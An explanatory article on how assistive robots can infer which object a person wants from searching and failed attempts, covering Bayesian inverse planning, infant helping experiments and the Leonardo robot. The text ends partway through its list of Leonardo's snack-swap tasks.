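# How assistive robots infer what a person is looking for from searching and failed attempts

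## What searching and repeated attempts can tell a robot

An assistive robot helps a person with everyday physical tasks such as fetching, carrying and opening things. In the simplest arrangement, the robot carries out the person's commands. But commands take effort, and some people cannot easily give them, so roboticists have also tried to let the robot work out what a person wants from what the person does, which is called goal inference. Searching for an object and repeatedly trying and failing to do something are both behaviours well suited to goal inference.

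A person in a kitchen opens and closes one drawer, then another, looks along the counter and goes back to the first drawer. The person wants the scissors but says nothing. An onlooker would probably guess within seconds that the person is looking for something. Guessing which object would take longer, and the guess might well be wrong.

A robot in the same kitchen has to work out whether the person is searching, for which object, and where to look next. Xie, Lin and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts posed much the same questions in *Intention-Based Coordination and Interface Design for Human-Robot Cooperative Search*.

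A robot can recognize searching from how a person's movements fit together. Someone putting cutlery away may open the same two drawers as someone searching, but arrives with something in hand and leaves without it. A searcher tends to close drawers without taking anything out or putting anything in, and returns to places already tried. To tell the difference, the robot must compare these movements with other things people do in that room, but it does not yet need any idea of what the object is.

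To work out which object the person wants, the robot needs to know something about the home. Someone searching kitchen drawers is more likely to want scissors, tape or a corkscrew than a coat. If a corkscrew lay in plain view in the second drawer and the person left it there, they probably do not want it. Earlier events matter too, since an unopened parcel on the counter makes scissors more likely even before the person opens a drawer.

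Where a person will look next depends on the object, where they think it might be, and which places they have already ruled out. The kitchens in *HD-EPIC* (2025), a collection of first-person household videos, have on average 7.8 drawers and 12.2 cupboards, so a random guess at where the person will look next would be right about one time in twenty. A robot that predicts this more accurately can search somewhere else in the meantime or keep out of the way.

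### Cues, goals and beliefs

A cue is an observable behaviour, such as opening a drawer or repeating an action, that carries information about a goal. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes the most basic notion of a goal as the aim of bringing about a particular state of the environment. In the kitchen, that state is having the scissors in hand, and the scissors are the target object. A goal can also be part of a larger one. The person wants the scissors in order to open the parcel, so a robot that slit the parcel open would serve the larger goal without finding the target object.

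A belief is what a person takes to be true about the world, and it can be false. Suppose someone moved the scissors to the study last night. A person who doesn't know this and goes back to the first drawer is acting sensibly on a false belief. Psychologists recreate this situation in false-belief experiments. If a robot saw the scissors being moved but ignored the person's beliefs, it would conclude that the person wants something else that is actually in the drawer.

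The robot can observe only outward behaviour. Cameras on the robot or in the room track the person's position, which the robot can use to work out where the person pauses. A pause at an open drawer suggests inspection, though people also pause to think. The robot can also detect hand movements such as reaches, pulls and repeated tugs at something that will not open. It can register which containers the person opens, in what order and for how long, and which objects the person handles and puts back. Putting an object back is among the more useful cues, because it suggests that the person was looking for something else.

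People look at an object up to a second before they interact with it. *HD-EPIC* used this to identify which drawer or cupboard an action involved, choosing the one the person had looked at longest during the preceding second. Gaze also provides information when the hands are idle, such as when the person looks along the counter. *Eye Gaze as a Signal for Conveying User Attention* (2025) reports a median error of 1.5 degrees for the tracker in one pair of research glasses, or about five centimetres at two metres. That is precise enough to tell most drawers from their neighbours, but not the scissors from the tape beside them. The person also has to wear the glasses. If they don't, a robot watching from the doorway has only a rougher estimate, often based on little more than the turn of the head.

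A robot cannot directly observe which object a person is looking for, what the person believes, or why they make a particular movement. A person who returns to the first drawer may suspect that the scissors were there all along, under the dishcloths. They may instead have given up on scissors and remembered a knife in that drawer, or they may want to pick up some batteries before carrying on with the search. Baker and colleagues begin with a similar example, a woman who stops in the street, turns round and runs the other way. Her movements would be the same whether she was acting erratically, had changed her mind, or had finished an errand and was hurrying to the next one.

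### Bayes' rule

Because one piece of behaviour fits several goals, the most a robot can do is work out how probable each goal is. Bayes' rule is the standard way to compute this. It combines how probable a goal was before the person did anything with how well that goal would account for what the person then did. In the form that Baker and colleagues use:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

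The vertical bar means "given" and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour if the person had that goal. The second is the prior, the probability of the goal before the robot observes the behaviour. The robot multiplies the two for every candidate goal, then scales the results so they add to one.

An action changes the robot's estimate only if it is more likely for some goals than for others. Someone who wants tape is about as likely to open a kitchen drawer as someone who wants scissors, so seeing a person open one barely changes the relative probability of those two objects, but it makes the coat much less likely. If the list of candidates also includes "not searching at all", the robot can estimate whether the person is searching and for what in a single calculation. The robot can never infer an object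 that is missing from the list, however long it watches.

A robot can predict a person's next move without first deciding which object they want. It can work out what the person would do next under each possible goal and average those predictions, giving more weight to the more probable goals.

In the 2009 model, agents see their whole surroundings, so their beliefs are true. Someone searching a kitchen cannot see inside closed drawers and may be wrong about what they contain, so a robot watching the search has to estimate the person's beliefs together with their goal.

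### Inference before language

People begin to infer goals from behaviour before they can say much. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) let 24 children aged 18 months watch a man run into small difficulties. He dropped a marker and reached for it without success. He bumped into closed cabinet doors with his hands full of magazines, and a book slipped off a stack he was building. He also dropped a spoon through a hole in a box and tried to retrieve it, unaware of a flap in the side.

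Each of the ten tasks had a second version in which nearly the same thing happened but posed no problem. For instance, the man threw the marker down on purpose. Every child saw five tasks with the problem and five without, so 12 children saw each version of each task. In the problem version, the man looked only at the object for the first ten seconds, then back and forth between the object and the child. After twenty seconds, he also put his problem into words.

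In six of the ten tasks, the children did the helpful thing significantly more often when there was a problem, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. They helped after 5.2 seconds on average, and 84 per cent of the helpful acts came within the first ten seconds, before the man had looked at the child or said what was wrong. The comparison with the problem-free versions makes it unlikely that toddlers simply enjoy picking up whatever falls. Four tasks showed no difference between the versions, though, so toddlers either do not recognise some failed attempts or do not act on them. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, a review of such experiments, reports that infants in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru also helped without a request or a reward, at somewhat different overall rates.

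The same study included three young, human-raised chimpanzees, and a caretaker they knew well played the person in difficulty. They helped reliably only when she was reaching for something. The three fetched the object 5, 10 and 9 times when she reached for it, and 0, 3 and 0 times in the control version. They did not help reliably with obstacles, wrong results or wrong methods, even in two extra tasks designed to make the problem more obvious. Three animals is a very small sample, and *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) later found that semi-free-ranging chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human as much as infants did.

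Warneken and Tomasello suspect that an outstretched arm makes it easy to see what a person wants and how to help. That seems right, and it applies to robots too. A robot can identify the object from the direction of the reach alone, but to understand why someone is bumping into a cabinet, it has to know what cabinets are for and notice that the person is carrying magazines.

In the first experiment of *12- and 18-Month-Olds Point to Provide Information for Others* (Liszkowski, Carpenter and colleagues, 2006), a woman dropped an object, apparently without noticing, and then looked around for it. The 53 infants pointed to it on 58 per cent of trials. But a falling object attracts attention, and the woman asked where it was after only about five seconds, so the infants may have been reacting to the fall or the question rather than to her searching.

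The second experiment dealt with both problems. It gave 12 trials each to 32 infants, half of them 12 months old and half 18 months. The woman picked up one of two objects, such as a hole punch, named it, used it twice and left the other object alone. Both objects then disappeared from her sight in the same way, on some trials without any fall or noise. When she needed the hole punch again, she looked at the place where it had been, raised her palms, frowned and muttered. After about 15 seconds she asked aloud where it was, and about ten seconds later she asked again, addressing the infant by name.

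The younger infants pointed to the object she needed on 24 per cent of trials and to the other object on 9 per cent. The older infants did so on 35 and 10 per cent. Four fifths of all points came before she asked anything. Since the infants pointed on fewer than half of the trials, not pointing is weak evidence that an infant failed to understand.

They had also just watched the woman use the hole punch and heard her name it, and they could see where it was now. In Bayesian terms, much of their inference came from the prior, and the search mainly had to show that she wanted the hole punch back. A robot that enters the kitchen when the second drawer is already open has no such prior.

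Psychologists disagree about why infants point. In *Infant Pointing*, Southgate, van Maanen and Csibra interpret 12-month-olds' pointing as a kind of question, a way to learn something from the adult. If so, an infant might favour the hole punch because the woman had just made it interesting, and the result would tell us less about how infants understand a search. However, in *Varieties of altruism in children and chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2009) cite later work in which infants pointed more often to objects whose location the adult did not know, which fits better with informing the adult than with asking a question.

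Inferring a goal and acting on it are separate steps, as a recent comparison of toddlers and pets illustrates. Eötvös Loránd University's *Dogs are more like toddlers than cats* (2026) describes how Melitta Csepregi and colleagues had a parent or owner look for a dishwashing sponge that an experimenter had hidden while the toddler, dog or cat watched. The caregiver also spoke while searching, repeating "I can't find it. What should I do?", according to Scientific American's *Science confirms*. More than three quarters of the toddlers and dogs showed where the sponge was or fetched it. Cats paid attention but rarely helped until the experimenter hid their own favourite treat or toy. They may have understood the search for the sponge but not cared, though the experiment cannot settle this. A robot's designers have to make the second step explicit, because proactive help, meaning help that the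 robot starts unasked, requires a decision to step in as well as an estimate of the goal.

### Three views of the robot's task

Researchers disagree about where a robot should get the likelihoods that Bayes' rule requires, and some doubt that it should rely on them much.

Inverse planning assumes that people choose actions that serve their goals, given their beliefs. A robot with a model of such planning can therefore infer which goal and beliefs would explain why a person searched particular drawers. The model also applies to rooms and objects for which nobody has collected examples.

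Those who favour learned patterns argue that real behaviour is too irregular for any planning model to capture fully, and that a system trained on many recordings of people searching and struggling will learn patterns its designers didn't think to specify. Such a system doesn't need an explicit model of the person's beliefs, but its training examples must be varied enough to resemble the situations the robot will meet.

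Others would let the person say what the goal is, since the person already knows what the target object is and can often settle the question with a word, while observation gives only a probable answer. In this view, the robot should focus on carrying out requests well and asking when it is unsure, so that the person keeps control over whether and when help comes.

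## Reasoning backwards from a search to the object wanted

Inverse planning starts from the fact that people's behaviour depends on both their goals and their beliefs. Someone looking for scissors searches the kitchen or the study depending on where they think the scissors are. Two people may open the same drawer for different things, one for the scissors usually kept there and the other for tape that someone said was there. A fixed rule for inferring goals from movements would have to change whenever a person's beliefs changed.

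A model of planning avoids this because its designers specify once how a person with a given goal and belief would act. This is the strongest argument for inverse planning, and it is why the method also works in unfamiliar kitchens.

A person's behaviour depends on both their goal and their beliefs, so the robot has to infer the two together. Someone who walks into the study may want the scissors and think the scissors are there, or may want a book and know that the bookshelf is there. If the robot has just heard someone tell the person that the scissors are in the study, the first explanation becomes more probable, even though the person's movements are the same.

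### From a goal and a belief to a search

The robot first needs a forward model, which predicts what a person will do from what they want and believe. Researchers often use a partially observable Markov decision process, which describes someone acting step by step in surroundings that they can only partly see. It represents the person's beliefs as probabilities, such as a 60 per cent chance that the scissors are in the first drawer, 30 per cent that they are in the second and 10 per cent that they are somewhere else.

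At each step, the person sees what is in view, updates their belief about where the object is, and chooses an action by weighing the chance of finding the object against the effort. Suppose the scissors are not in the first drawer, and the person would certainly have noticed them there. The probability that they are in the second drawer then rises to 75 per cent, and the combined probability for the other places rises to 25 per cent. The person will probably open the second drawer next, unless it is so far away that a less likely place nearby is worth trying first.

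Researchers can measure starting probabilities like these. For *Why are the batteries in the microwave?* (2021), Rehrig, Cheng and colleagues showed 153 people drawings of a kitchen and a living room and asked how strongly they expected the average person to find each of eleven objects in twelve places. On a seven-point scale, the mug in the cabinet scored 6.28 and the phone in the oven 1.33. An invented object, the "blicket", scored about the same everywhere, as expected if the ratings reflect knowledge of real objects.

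In a second experiment, ten people searched the same rooms on a screen, and in some rounds the objects were mostly in unlikely places. Half the participants learned over repeated sessions to look in those places. Average ratings can therefore give a robot a starting point, but it will have to revise them for a household that keeps things in unusual places, such as scissors in the bathroom.

### People usually choose the better action

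If the model assumed that people always choose the best action, one detour would give the true goal a probability of zero, and no later evidence could bring it back. Most inverse planning therefore assumes that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, use the standard formula for this, which in simplified notation is:

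P(a | g) = exp(−β × C(a, g)) / Σ exp(−β × C(a′, g))

Here a is an action, g is the goal, and C(a, g) is the estimated minimum cost of reaching the goal when the person starts with that action. The denominator sums over every action a′ available to the person, so the probabilities add to one. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the lower-cost option.

Suppose that getting the scissors takes two units of effort if the person starts with the drawer and three if they start with the cupboard. With β at 0, the person is equally likely to start with either. They start with the drawer 73 per cent of the time when β is 1, and 98 per cent of the time when β is 4.

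β also determines how much the robot learns from each movement. When it is high, one step in the wrong direction counts heavily against a goal, and when it is low the robot needs many steps to reach a conclusion. The formula treats departures from the best action as random slips, whereas other models build the mistakes into the planning itself.

### Running the model backwards

For each combination of goal and belief, the robot computes how probable the observed actions would have been, and Bayes' rule turns the results into probabilities for the combinations. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *MMToM-QA*, apply this to simulated people looking for everyday objects in simulated flats. Written out for the whole course of a search, the formula is:

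P(g, b₀…b_T | a₁…a_T, s₁…s_T) ∝ P(g) × P(b₀) × ∏ₜ [ P(bₜ | bₜ₋₁, sₜ) × P(aₜ | g, bₜ) ]

The left side is the joint probability of the goal g and the person's beliefs b from the start to step T, given the actions a and the successive states s of the surroundings. The sign ∏ₜ means that the robot multiplies the bracket for every step from 1 to T. The factors on the right are:

- P(g), the prior probability of the goal.
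- P(b₀), the probability that the person started with a particular belief, such as that the scissors were in the first drawer.
- P(bₜ | bₜ₋₁, sₜ), the probability that the person's belief changes from bₜ₋₁ to bₜ after seeing what is visible at step t.
- P(aₜ | g, bₜ), the probability that a person with this goal and this belief would choose the action the robot observed. The formula with β supplies it, with costs that now depend on where the person thinks the object is.

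To find the probability that the person wants the scissors, the robot adds up the probabilities of every combination of goal and belief that includes the scissors as the goal. It can find the probability of a particular belief in the same way, by adding across goals. Working out how likely the person's actions are under each combination takes the most computation, because the robot has to plan on the person's behalf each time. Jin and colleagues speed this up by having a language model estimate that likelihood.

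### The student and the food trucks

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested whether such a model matches the inferences people make when they watch someone search. In the first experiment, a hungry student leaves the office to buy lunch from a Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food truck. The campus has only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. From the office the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. In the key scenario, the student walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, sees the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one.

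Sixteen participants watched short animations of such walks, with the area the student could see marked at each moment. They rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had believed about the far spot at the start. The researchers varied the trucks, the obstacles, the starting point and the path to produce 78 scenarios. They left out five that did not fit a rational plan and analysed the other 73.

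In the key scenario, participants judged that the student liked Mexican food best and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. The model's inferences matched these judgments. Every step takes a little effort, so a student who liked Korean food best would have stopped at the near truck. Walking past that truck makes sense if the student prefers another one and thinks it may be behind the building.

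Up to this point, a preference for Lebanese food and a preference for Mexican food explain the walk equally well. But a student who liked Lebanese food best would have stopped at that truck. This student turns back, so Mexican food is the favourite and Korean is the second choice. The student must also have thought there was a reasonable chance of finding the Mexican truck, or the walk would not have been worth the effort.

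The model can infer a desire for the Mexican truck even though it is not in the scene, because the goals it considers include all three trucks, present or not, and the beliefs it considers include false ones. A method that took the end of the path as the goal would have identified the Korean truck instead. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) reproduced the inference with a later model. If a person opens three kitchen drawers, takes nothing and moves on, a robot can reason in the same way that the person probably wants something that is not in any of them.

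When the far spot was empty, neither the participants nor the model could tell whether the student had hoped for Lebanese or Mexican food. A robot likewise learns less when a person searches an empty drawer than a full one, because the person has had nothing to reject.

Baker and colleagues compared their model with three simpler ones. The first assumed, like Baker and colleagues' 2009 model, that the student always knows where everything is. The second assumed that walking takes no effort. The third left out mental states and linked movement towards or away from a truck directly to the ratings, using ten weights fitted to the participants' answers. The table gives each model's correlation with the human judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

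| Model | What the student wants | What the student believed | Where the carts are (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model without false beliefs failed completely on the belief ratings and also did worse on the student's preferences, which supports the argument that goals and beliefs have to be inferred together. The movement model is a stronger alternative, since it did as well as the full model on beliefs. In a world this small, simple statistics of movement can be enough for one kind of judgement. However, the movement model was the weakest of the four on preferences, and the researchers had to fit 48 new weights before they could use it in the second experiment.

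In one experiment, 176 participants had to work out from a person's path which food cart stood where. They knew that the person liked cart A best, then B, then C, and that A and B might be closed. In one scenario, the person could see the north spot from the start, went to look at the west spot, and came back to buy lunch in the north. Most participants concluded that B was in the north, A in the west and C in the east. A must have been in the west and closed, because otherwise the person would have stayed there or gone on to check the east. A robot could use the same reasoning to work out what is in a drawer it cannot see into.

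These correlations measure agreement with human observers. The animated student had no real favourite, so the experiment cannot show how often the model would be right about an actual person. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate how rationally others behave, in which case a model that matches people's judgements would share the error. The researchers could also leave out the five walks that made no rational sense, but a robot has to deal with whatever the person does.

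### A corkscrew left in the drawer

For example, a robot may assume that a person entering the kitchen is equally likely to want a corkscrew, a mug or milk. The chance that the person opens the drawer first is 0.7 if they want the corkscrew, 0.1 if they want the mug and 0.05 if they want the milk. When the person opens the drawer first, the robot divides each of these likelihoods by their sum, 0.85, and gets a probability of about 0.82 for the corkscrew, 0.12 for the mug and 0.06 for the milk.

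The robot knows that the corkscrew is in the drawer. The person looks in and closes the drawer without taking anything. Someone who wants the mug or the milk would almost certainly do that, so the robot can set the likelihood at 1 for both. Someone who wants the corkscrew would do it only if they failed to notice it, so the likelihood for the corkscrew is the overlooking rate, the chance that a person looks in the right place and still misses the object.

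If the overlooking rate is 5 per cent, the robot multiplies the corkscrew's 0.82 by 0.05, leaves the other two figures as they are and rescales all three to add to one. The table shows the results for rates of 5 and 30 per cent.

| What the robot has observed | Corkscrew | Mug | Milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The person opens the drawer | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| The person closes it, taking nothing (overlooking rate 5%) | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
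| The person closes it, taking nothing (overlooking rate 30%) | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

If a person has had an object in view and left it, that is evidence that they want something else, but the evidence is weaker the more often the person overlooks things. The corkscrew and the mug are equally probable when the overlooking rate is one in seven, or about 14 per cent. Below that rate, the robot should now guess the mug. Above it, the corkscrew is still the best guess, and pointing it out would probably help.

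If the robot had known that there was no corkscrew in the drawer, the figures would have stayed at 0.82, 0.12 and 0.06, because everyone closes a drawer that does not contain what they want. The person's movements are the same in both cases, so a system that tracked only movements, without knowing what was in the drawer, could not distinguish them.

In some of the test questions by Jin and colleagues, a simulated person opens a container and closes it without taking anything. The answer counted as correct is that the person wants an object they have not yet seen. That conclusion is sound for someone who rarely overlooks things, but it would probably be wrong in the corkscrew example with a 30 per cent chance of overlooking the object.

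Overlooking rates of 5 and 30 per cent are both realistic. In one of the laboratory experiments in *How did I miss that?*, observers missed 3.6 per cent of targets when they were looking for specific objects, and 36.6 per cent when they were looking for anything in a category. So a person who wants "something to open this with" might pass over a corkscrew that someone looking for that particular corkscrew would have picked up.

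Nachtnebel, Cambronero-Delgadillo and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of different distractions on outdoor visual search and object memory*, took 61 volunteers round a university campus and asked them to look for signs, stickers, sculptures and other objects. The volunteers missed 34 per cent of the objects that were there. Everyone found a large statue and a bright yellow mailbox, but about nine in ten missed a particular letter in the writing on a façade. A robot would therefore need to assume a higher chance of a person overlooking small or half-covered objects, rather than use a single rate for each person. Many of the missed objects were far away, so people probably overlook fewer objects in an open drawer at arm's length.

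Distraction and age also affect how well people search. On the campus, people who counted backwards in threes while searching made more errors than people who listened to a podcast, though there were only 15 in each group. *Effects of age and eccentricity on visual target detection* cites earlier findings that older adults search complex scenes more slowly and less accurately. So for some of the people most likely to have an assistive robot, leaving an object in a drawer may be the weakest evidence that they don't want it.

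The overlooking rate also helps explain why people go back to places they have already searched. Suppose the person who gave the scissors a 60 per cent chance of being in the first drawer and 30 per cent in the second has now looked in both without success. If they know they miss things 30 per cent of the time, the first drawer is again the most likely place, at 49 per cent. If they know they miss things only 5 per cent of the time, the first drawer falls to 21 per cent and it makes more sense to look elsewhere. A robot whose model left out overlooking would have difficulty explaining the return to the first drawer, and might wrongly conclude that the person now wants something else.

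### What the robot has to know in advance

The corkscrew calculation assumes that the robot knows what was in the drawer and what the person could see of it. In the food-truck model, the student sees everything in a direct line of sight, which a program can compute exactly on a grid. A robot standing in the doorway may not see into the drawer at all. If it gives the corkscrew an even chance of being there, seeing the person close the drawer lowers the probability that they want the corkscrew only from 0.82 to 0.71, even if people overlook a visible corkscrew just 5 per cent of the time. If the corkscrew is there but completely hidden under dishcloths, the probability should not fall at all.

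Tracking the person's eyes would help only partly. *Look twice* explains that people sometimes look directly at the object they are searching for without realising they have found it.

An object missing from the robot's list also distorts the probabilities of the listed objects. In the example with a 5 per cent overlooking rate, the mug's probability rises from 0.12 to 0.54 only because the corkscrew has become unlikely and the probabilities must add to one. Suppose the list had also included tape, equally likely at the start, with a 0.6 chance that someone who wants it opens this drawer first. If the robot knew that the tape was not in the drawer that day, the same behaviour would give the tape a probability of about 0.76 and the mug only 0.13. A short list can therefore make a robot confident about the wrong object. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) notes that Bayesian methods of this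 kind typically consider only a finite set of goals or simple symbolic ones.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show that the computation needed for exact inference is proportional to the number of goals, multiplied by the planning effort per step and the number of steps, so doubling the number of candidate objects doubles the computation. Their calculation assumes that the person can see everything, and uncertain beliefs add far more computation. In a kitchen with 20 drawers and cupboards, about the average in the HD-EPIC videos, three hidden objects can be arranged in 8,000 ways, and a full representation of the person's beliefs includes a probability for each one. By comparison, the second food-truck experiment had only 24 possible worlds.

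Jin and colleagues treat the person's belief about each object's location separately, which reduces the 8,000 arrangements to 60 combinations of object and place. This ignores any connection between the objects' locations, such as the scissors and the tape usually being together. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) simplifies its calculation considerably by assuming that the person knows everything about the surroundings, but such a person would have no reason to search.

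Another way to save work is to consider only a few goals at a time and replace them as evidence comes in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this method with people's guesses in a word game. Their 100 participants watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed which word the person was spelling, out of 145 to 807 possible words per round. Their program proposes words that would complete the letters stacked so far, then uses inverse planning to discard those that no longer fit the person's moves. If someone puts "i" on top of "n" and "k", "pink" is a natural guess. If the person then puts "t" on top of "p", that guess becomes implausible, because someone spelling "pink" would need the "p" free.

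When the program considered only two candidates at a time, its guesses overlapped with people's slightly more than those from an exact calculation over all the words (0.35 against 0.31, where 1 is complete overlap). Like the participants, it sometimes held on to a misleading early guess. A robot using this method would need a good source of candidates, and common sense about households is harder to write down than a dictionary.

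Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, use a language model as that source. As a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, the language model proposes goals that suit the scene, such as opening the oven. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to weigh the goals by how well the joystick movements fit each one. It helps only when one goal's probability exceeds 0.8, and the person can still easily override it. If the movements point away from every goal on the list, the robot leaves the person in full control and the language model proposes new goals. This lets the robot detect that its list may be incomplete, which the corkscrew calculation cannot do.

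Eleven of the 12 participants preferred this system to the alternatives, which included steering the arm without help. They completed tasks about as quickly and as often as they did unaided, but spent less of the time steering. But a joystick supplies new evidence many times a second, while a person searching a kitchen may open only one drawer every few seconds.

Even from a complete list, a robot could not tell which of two objects a person wants if people look for both in the same places, as they might with scissors and tape. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes passive observation as unreliable when goals overlap in this way, and proposes that the robot choose actions that lead the person to reveal the goal sooner.

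## Inferring a goal from attempts that fail

A failed attempt is an action that does not produce the result the person intended. When a search succeeds, a watching robot can check its guess against the object the person picks up, such as a pair of scissors. But if the person keeps tugging at a locked box that stays shut, the robot never sees the intended result. A robot that treated the outcome as the goal would conclude that the person wanted the box closed.

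The direction of a person's effort can help a robot infer their goal. Someone who pulls a lid upwards is probably trying to open it, even if the lid does not move. Comparing successive attempts can tell the robot more. Suppose a person puts a key into a lock, flips the key over and then tries a different key. The goal probably involves the lock, since it is the same each time, and the person probably thinks the key is the problem, since that is what they change.

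Trying again after a failure is also evidence that a person wants what is in a box. Suppose that people who want the contents try again 80 per cent of the time, and people who are only fiddling with the box do so 30 per cent of the time. A robot that initially puts the chance that the person wants the contents at 20 per cent should raise it to about 83 per cent after three more tries. If the box holds several things, though, further tries do not help the robot work out which one the person wants.

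The robot also has to notice that an attempt has failed, so it must know what should have happened. *Toward Helpful Robot Teammates* (Gray and Breazeal, 2005) describes this ability in Leonardo, a humanoid robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Leonardo had an expected result for each action it could perform. When it recognised a person performing one of these actions, it checked whether the result followed. If it did not, Leonardo repeated the action for the person, or looked for a condition the person had not met and tried to meet it.

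### Toddlers who finish what an adult could not

Psychologists have tested whether small children can infer a result they have never seen. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, gave 40 children aged 18 months five objects made for the experiment. One was a box with a recessed button that set off a buzzer, and a stick for pressing it. Some children saw the experimenter press the button. Others saw him miss it with the stick, first to the left, then to the right, then too high. They also saw his hand slip off a dumbbell he was trying to pull apart, a string of beads fall outside a cup, a loop miss its hook and a square with a hole miss its peg. He did not look or sound disappointed.

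The children then had 20 seconds with each object. Those who had seen only failures completed the act in 40 of 50 trials, compared with 38 of 50 for those who had seen it succeed. They took about five seconds, with little trial and error. Two control groups completed it in 10 and 12 of 50 trials. One had watched the experimenter handle the objects without attempting the act, and the other had seen no demonstration.

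In a second experiment, 60 other children watched either a person or a mechanical device fail to pull the dumbbell apart. The device had pincers that slipped off the ends much as the person's fingers did. Sixty per cent of the children who watched the person then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10 per cent of those who watched the device, although both groups had paid close attention. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds understand people, but not machines, as having goals.

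However, the infants may have worked out what to do from the objects alone. A child who sees beads next to a cup may put them in without thinking about what the adult wanted. Huang, Heyes and Charman tested this with copies of Meltzoff's objects in *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”* (2002). Some infants saw each object before and after the completed act, while a screen hid the act itself. In a second experiment, others saw the experimenter hold the two parts about a centimetre apart, or hold the dumbbell still. The table shows how often infants completed the act within 20 seconds.

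| What the infants saw | 1995 experiment | 2002, first experiment | 2002, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The completed act | 76% | 76% | 70% |
| Failed attempts | 80% | 54% | 44% |
| Only the objects before and after | – | 48% | 39% |
| The parts held close together | – | – | 48% |
| The objects handled in some other way | 20% | 25% | – |
| No demonstration | 24% | – | – |

Infants who had only seen the parts close together did about as well as infants who had seen failed attempts. In the first experiment, 60 per cent of first actions were correct after a successful demonstration, but only 32 per cent were correct after failed attempts, which suggests that many infants explored the objects before finding what to do.

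These experiments had ten infants in each group, so they cannot rule out that infants also read the adult's intention. Huang and colleagues mention that Bellagamba and Tomasello repeated Meltzoff's result in 1999 with 18-month-olds, though 12-month-olds seldom completed the acts. The result with the mechanical device is also hard to explain by the objects alone, since the dumbbell was the same in both cases. The children most likely drew on both the objects and the adult's effort.

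A robot can also use both knowledge of objects and the person's movements. Knowing that beads go into cups gives it a good prior, but such knowledge is misleading when someone uses an object in an unusual way, such as prising open a tin with a spoon. A robot that relied only on what spoons are for would expect the person to eat, whereas the upward force on the lid suggests that they want to open the tin.

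### Helping someone at the wrong box

In Meltzoff's experiment, the adult knew where everything was. Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009), in *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm*, added a false belief. An adult put a toy in one of two boxes, and someone else moved it to the other box while the adult was either away or watching. The adult then struggled to open the first box, which was now empty.

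If the adult had not seen the toy moved, 18-month-olds tended to open the other box and get the toy. If the adult had seen the move, the infants tended to help open the empty box, even though the adult's struggle looked the same. This fits inverse planning, because an adult who thinks the toy is in the box is trying to get the toy, while an adult who knows the box is empty must want something else from it. Results for 16-month-olds were similar but less clear.

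Cognition and Culture's *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?* discusses another explanation, from Priewasser and colleagues. They suggest that infants consider what there is good reason to do in the actual situation, without representing anyone's beliefs. Getting the toy is a sensible aim, so infants help with that unless the adult's behaviour points to another aim, as it does when the adult watched the toy move and still goes to the empty box.

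Infants might also follow a simple rule, such as that people look for things where they last saw them. Buttelmann, Over and colleagues (2014) responded to this kind of objection with an experiment in which a box had unexpected contents. In the toy experiment, a robot would need only the simple rule to predict that the adult wants whatever was in the box when they last looked. The rule would not cover someone who opens a biscuit tin for the first time expecting biscuits and finds sewing things.

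Other laboratories have struggled to replicate findings about false beliefs in infancy. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) describe conflicting results across research groups. In *Probing the depth of infants' theory of mind*, Poulin-Dubois and Yott (2018) found that infants did not perform consistently across false-belief tasks. Buttelmann and two colleagues defended the research. In *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues replied that Buttelmann's group had underestimated the replication crisis and that the question remains open.

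It is therefore too early to cite infants as proof that inferring a false belief from a struggle is easy. Even if infants cannot make this inference, a robot can if it knows who saw the toy being moved.

### Leonardo and the swapped snacks

Breazeal, Gray and Berlin (2009), in *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots*, gave Leonardo a very similar problem. An experimenter hid cookies in one box and chips in another, then locked both. In most of the tasks, the experimenter swapped the contents while an actor working with the researchers was out of the room. The actor then came back and tried to open one of the boxes. The helper, either Leonardo or a human participant, had to work out which snack the actor wanted.

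The boxes had combination locks with two working dials. In the human study, the actor started at zero and tried each number in order, tugging at the lock after each one. The right number was always 21, so the lock opened after 30 to 45 seconds. Until then, the helper saw a long series of failed attempts and had time to step in.

The researchers used four tasks, the last of which had two parts:

1. Nobody swapped the snacks. The actor tried to open the box with the chips, so the actor wanted chips.
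2. The experimenter swapped the snacks while the actor was away. The actor tried the box that had held the cookies and now held the chips. The actor wanted cookies.
3. Each box had a padlock. The key to the cookie box lay in plain view, but the key to the chip box was locked in a third box. The experimenter swapped the snacks while the actor was away, and the actor then tried to open the third box. The actor wanted the key in order to get the chips, which were now in the box whose key was in plain view.
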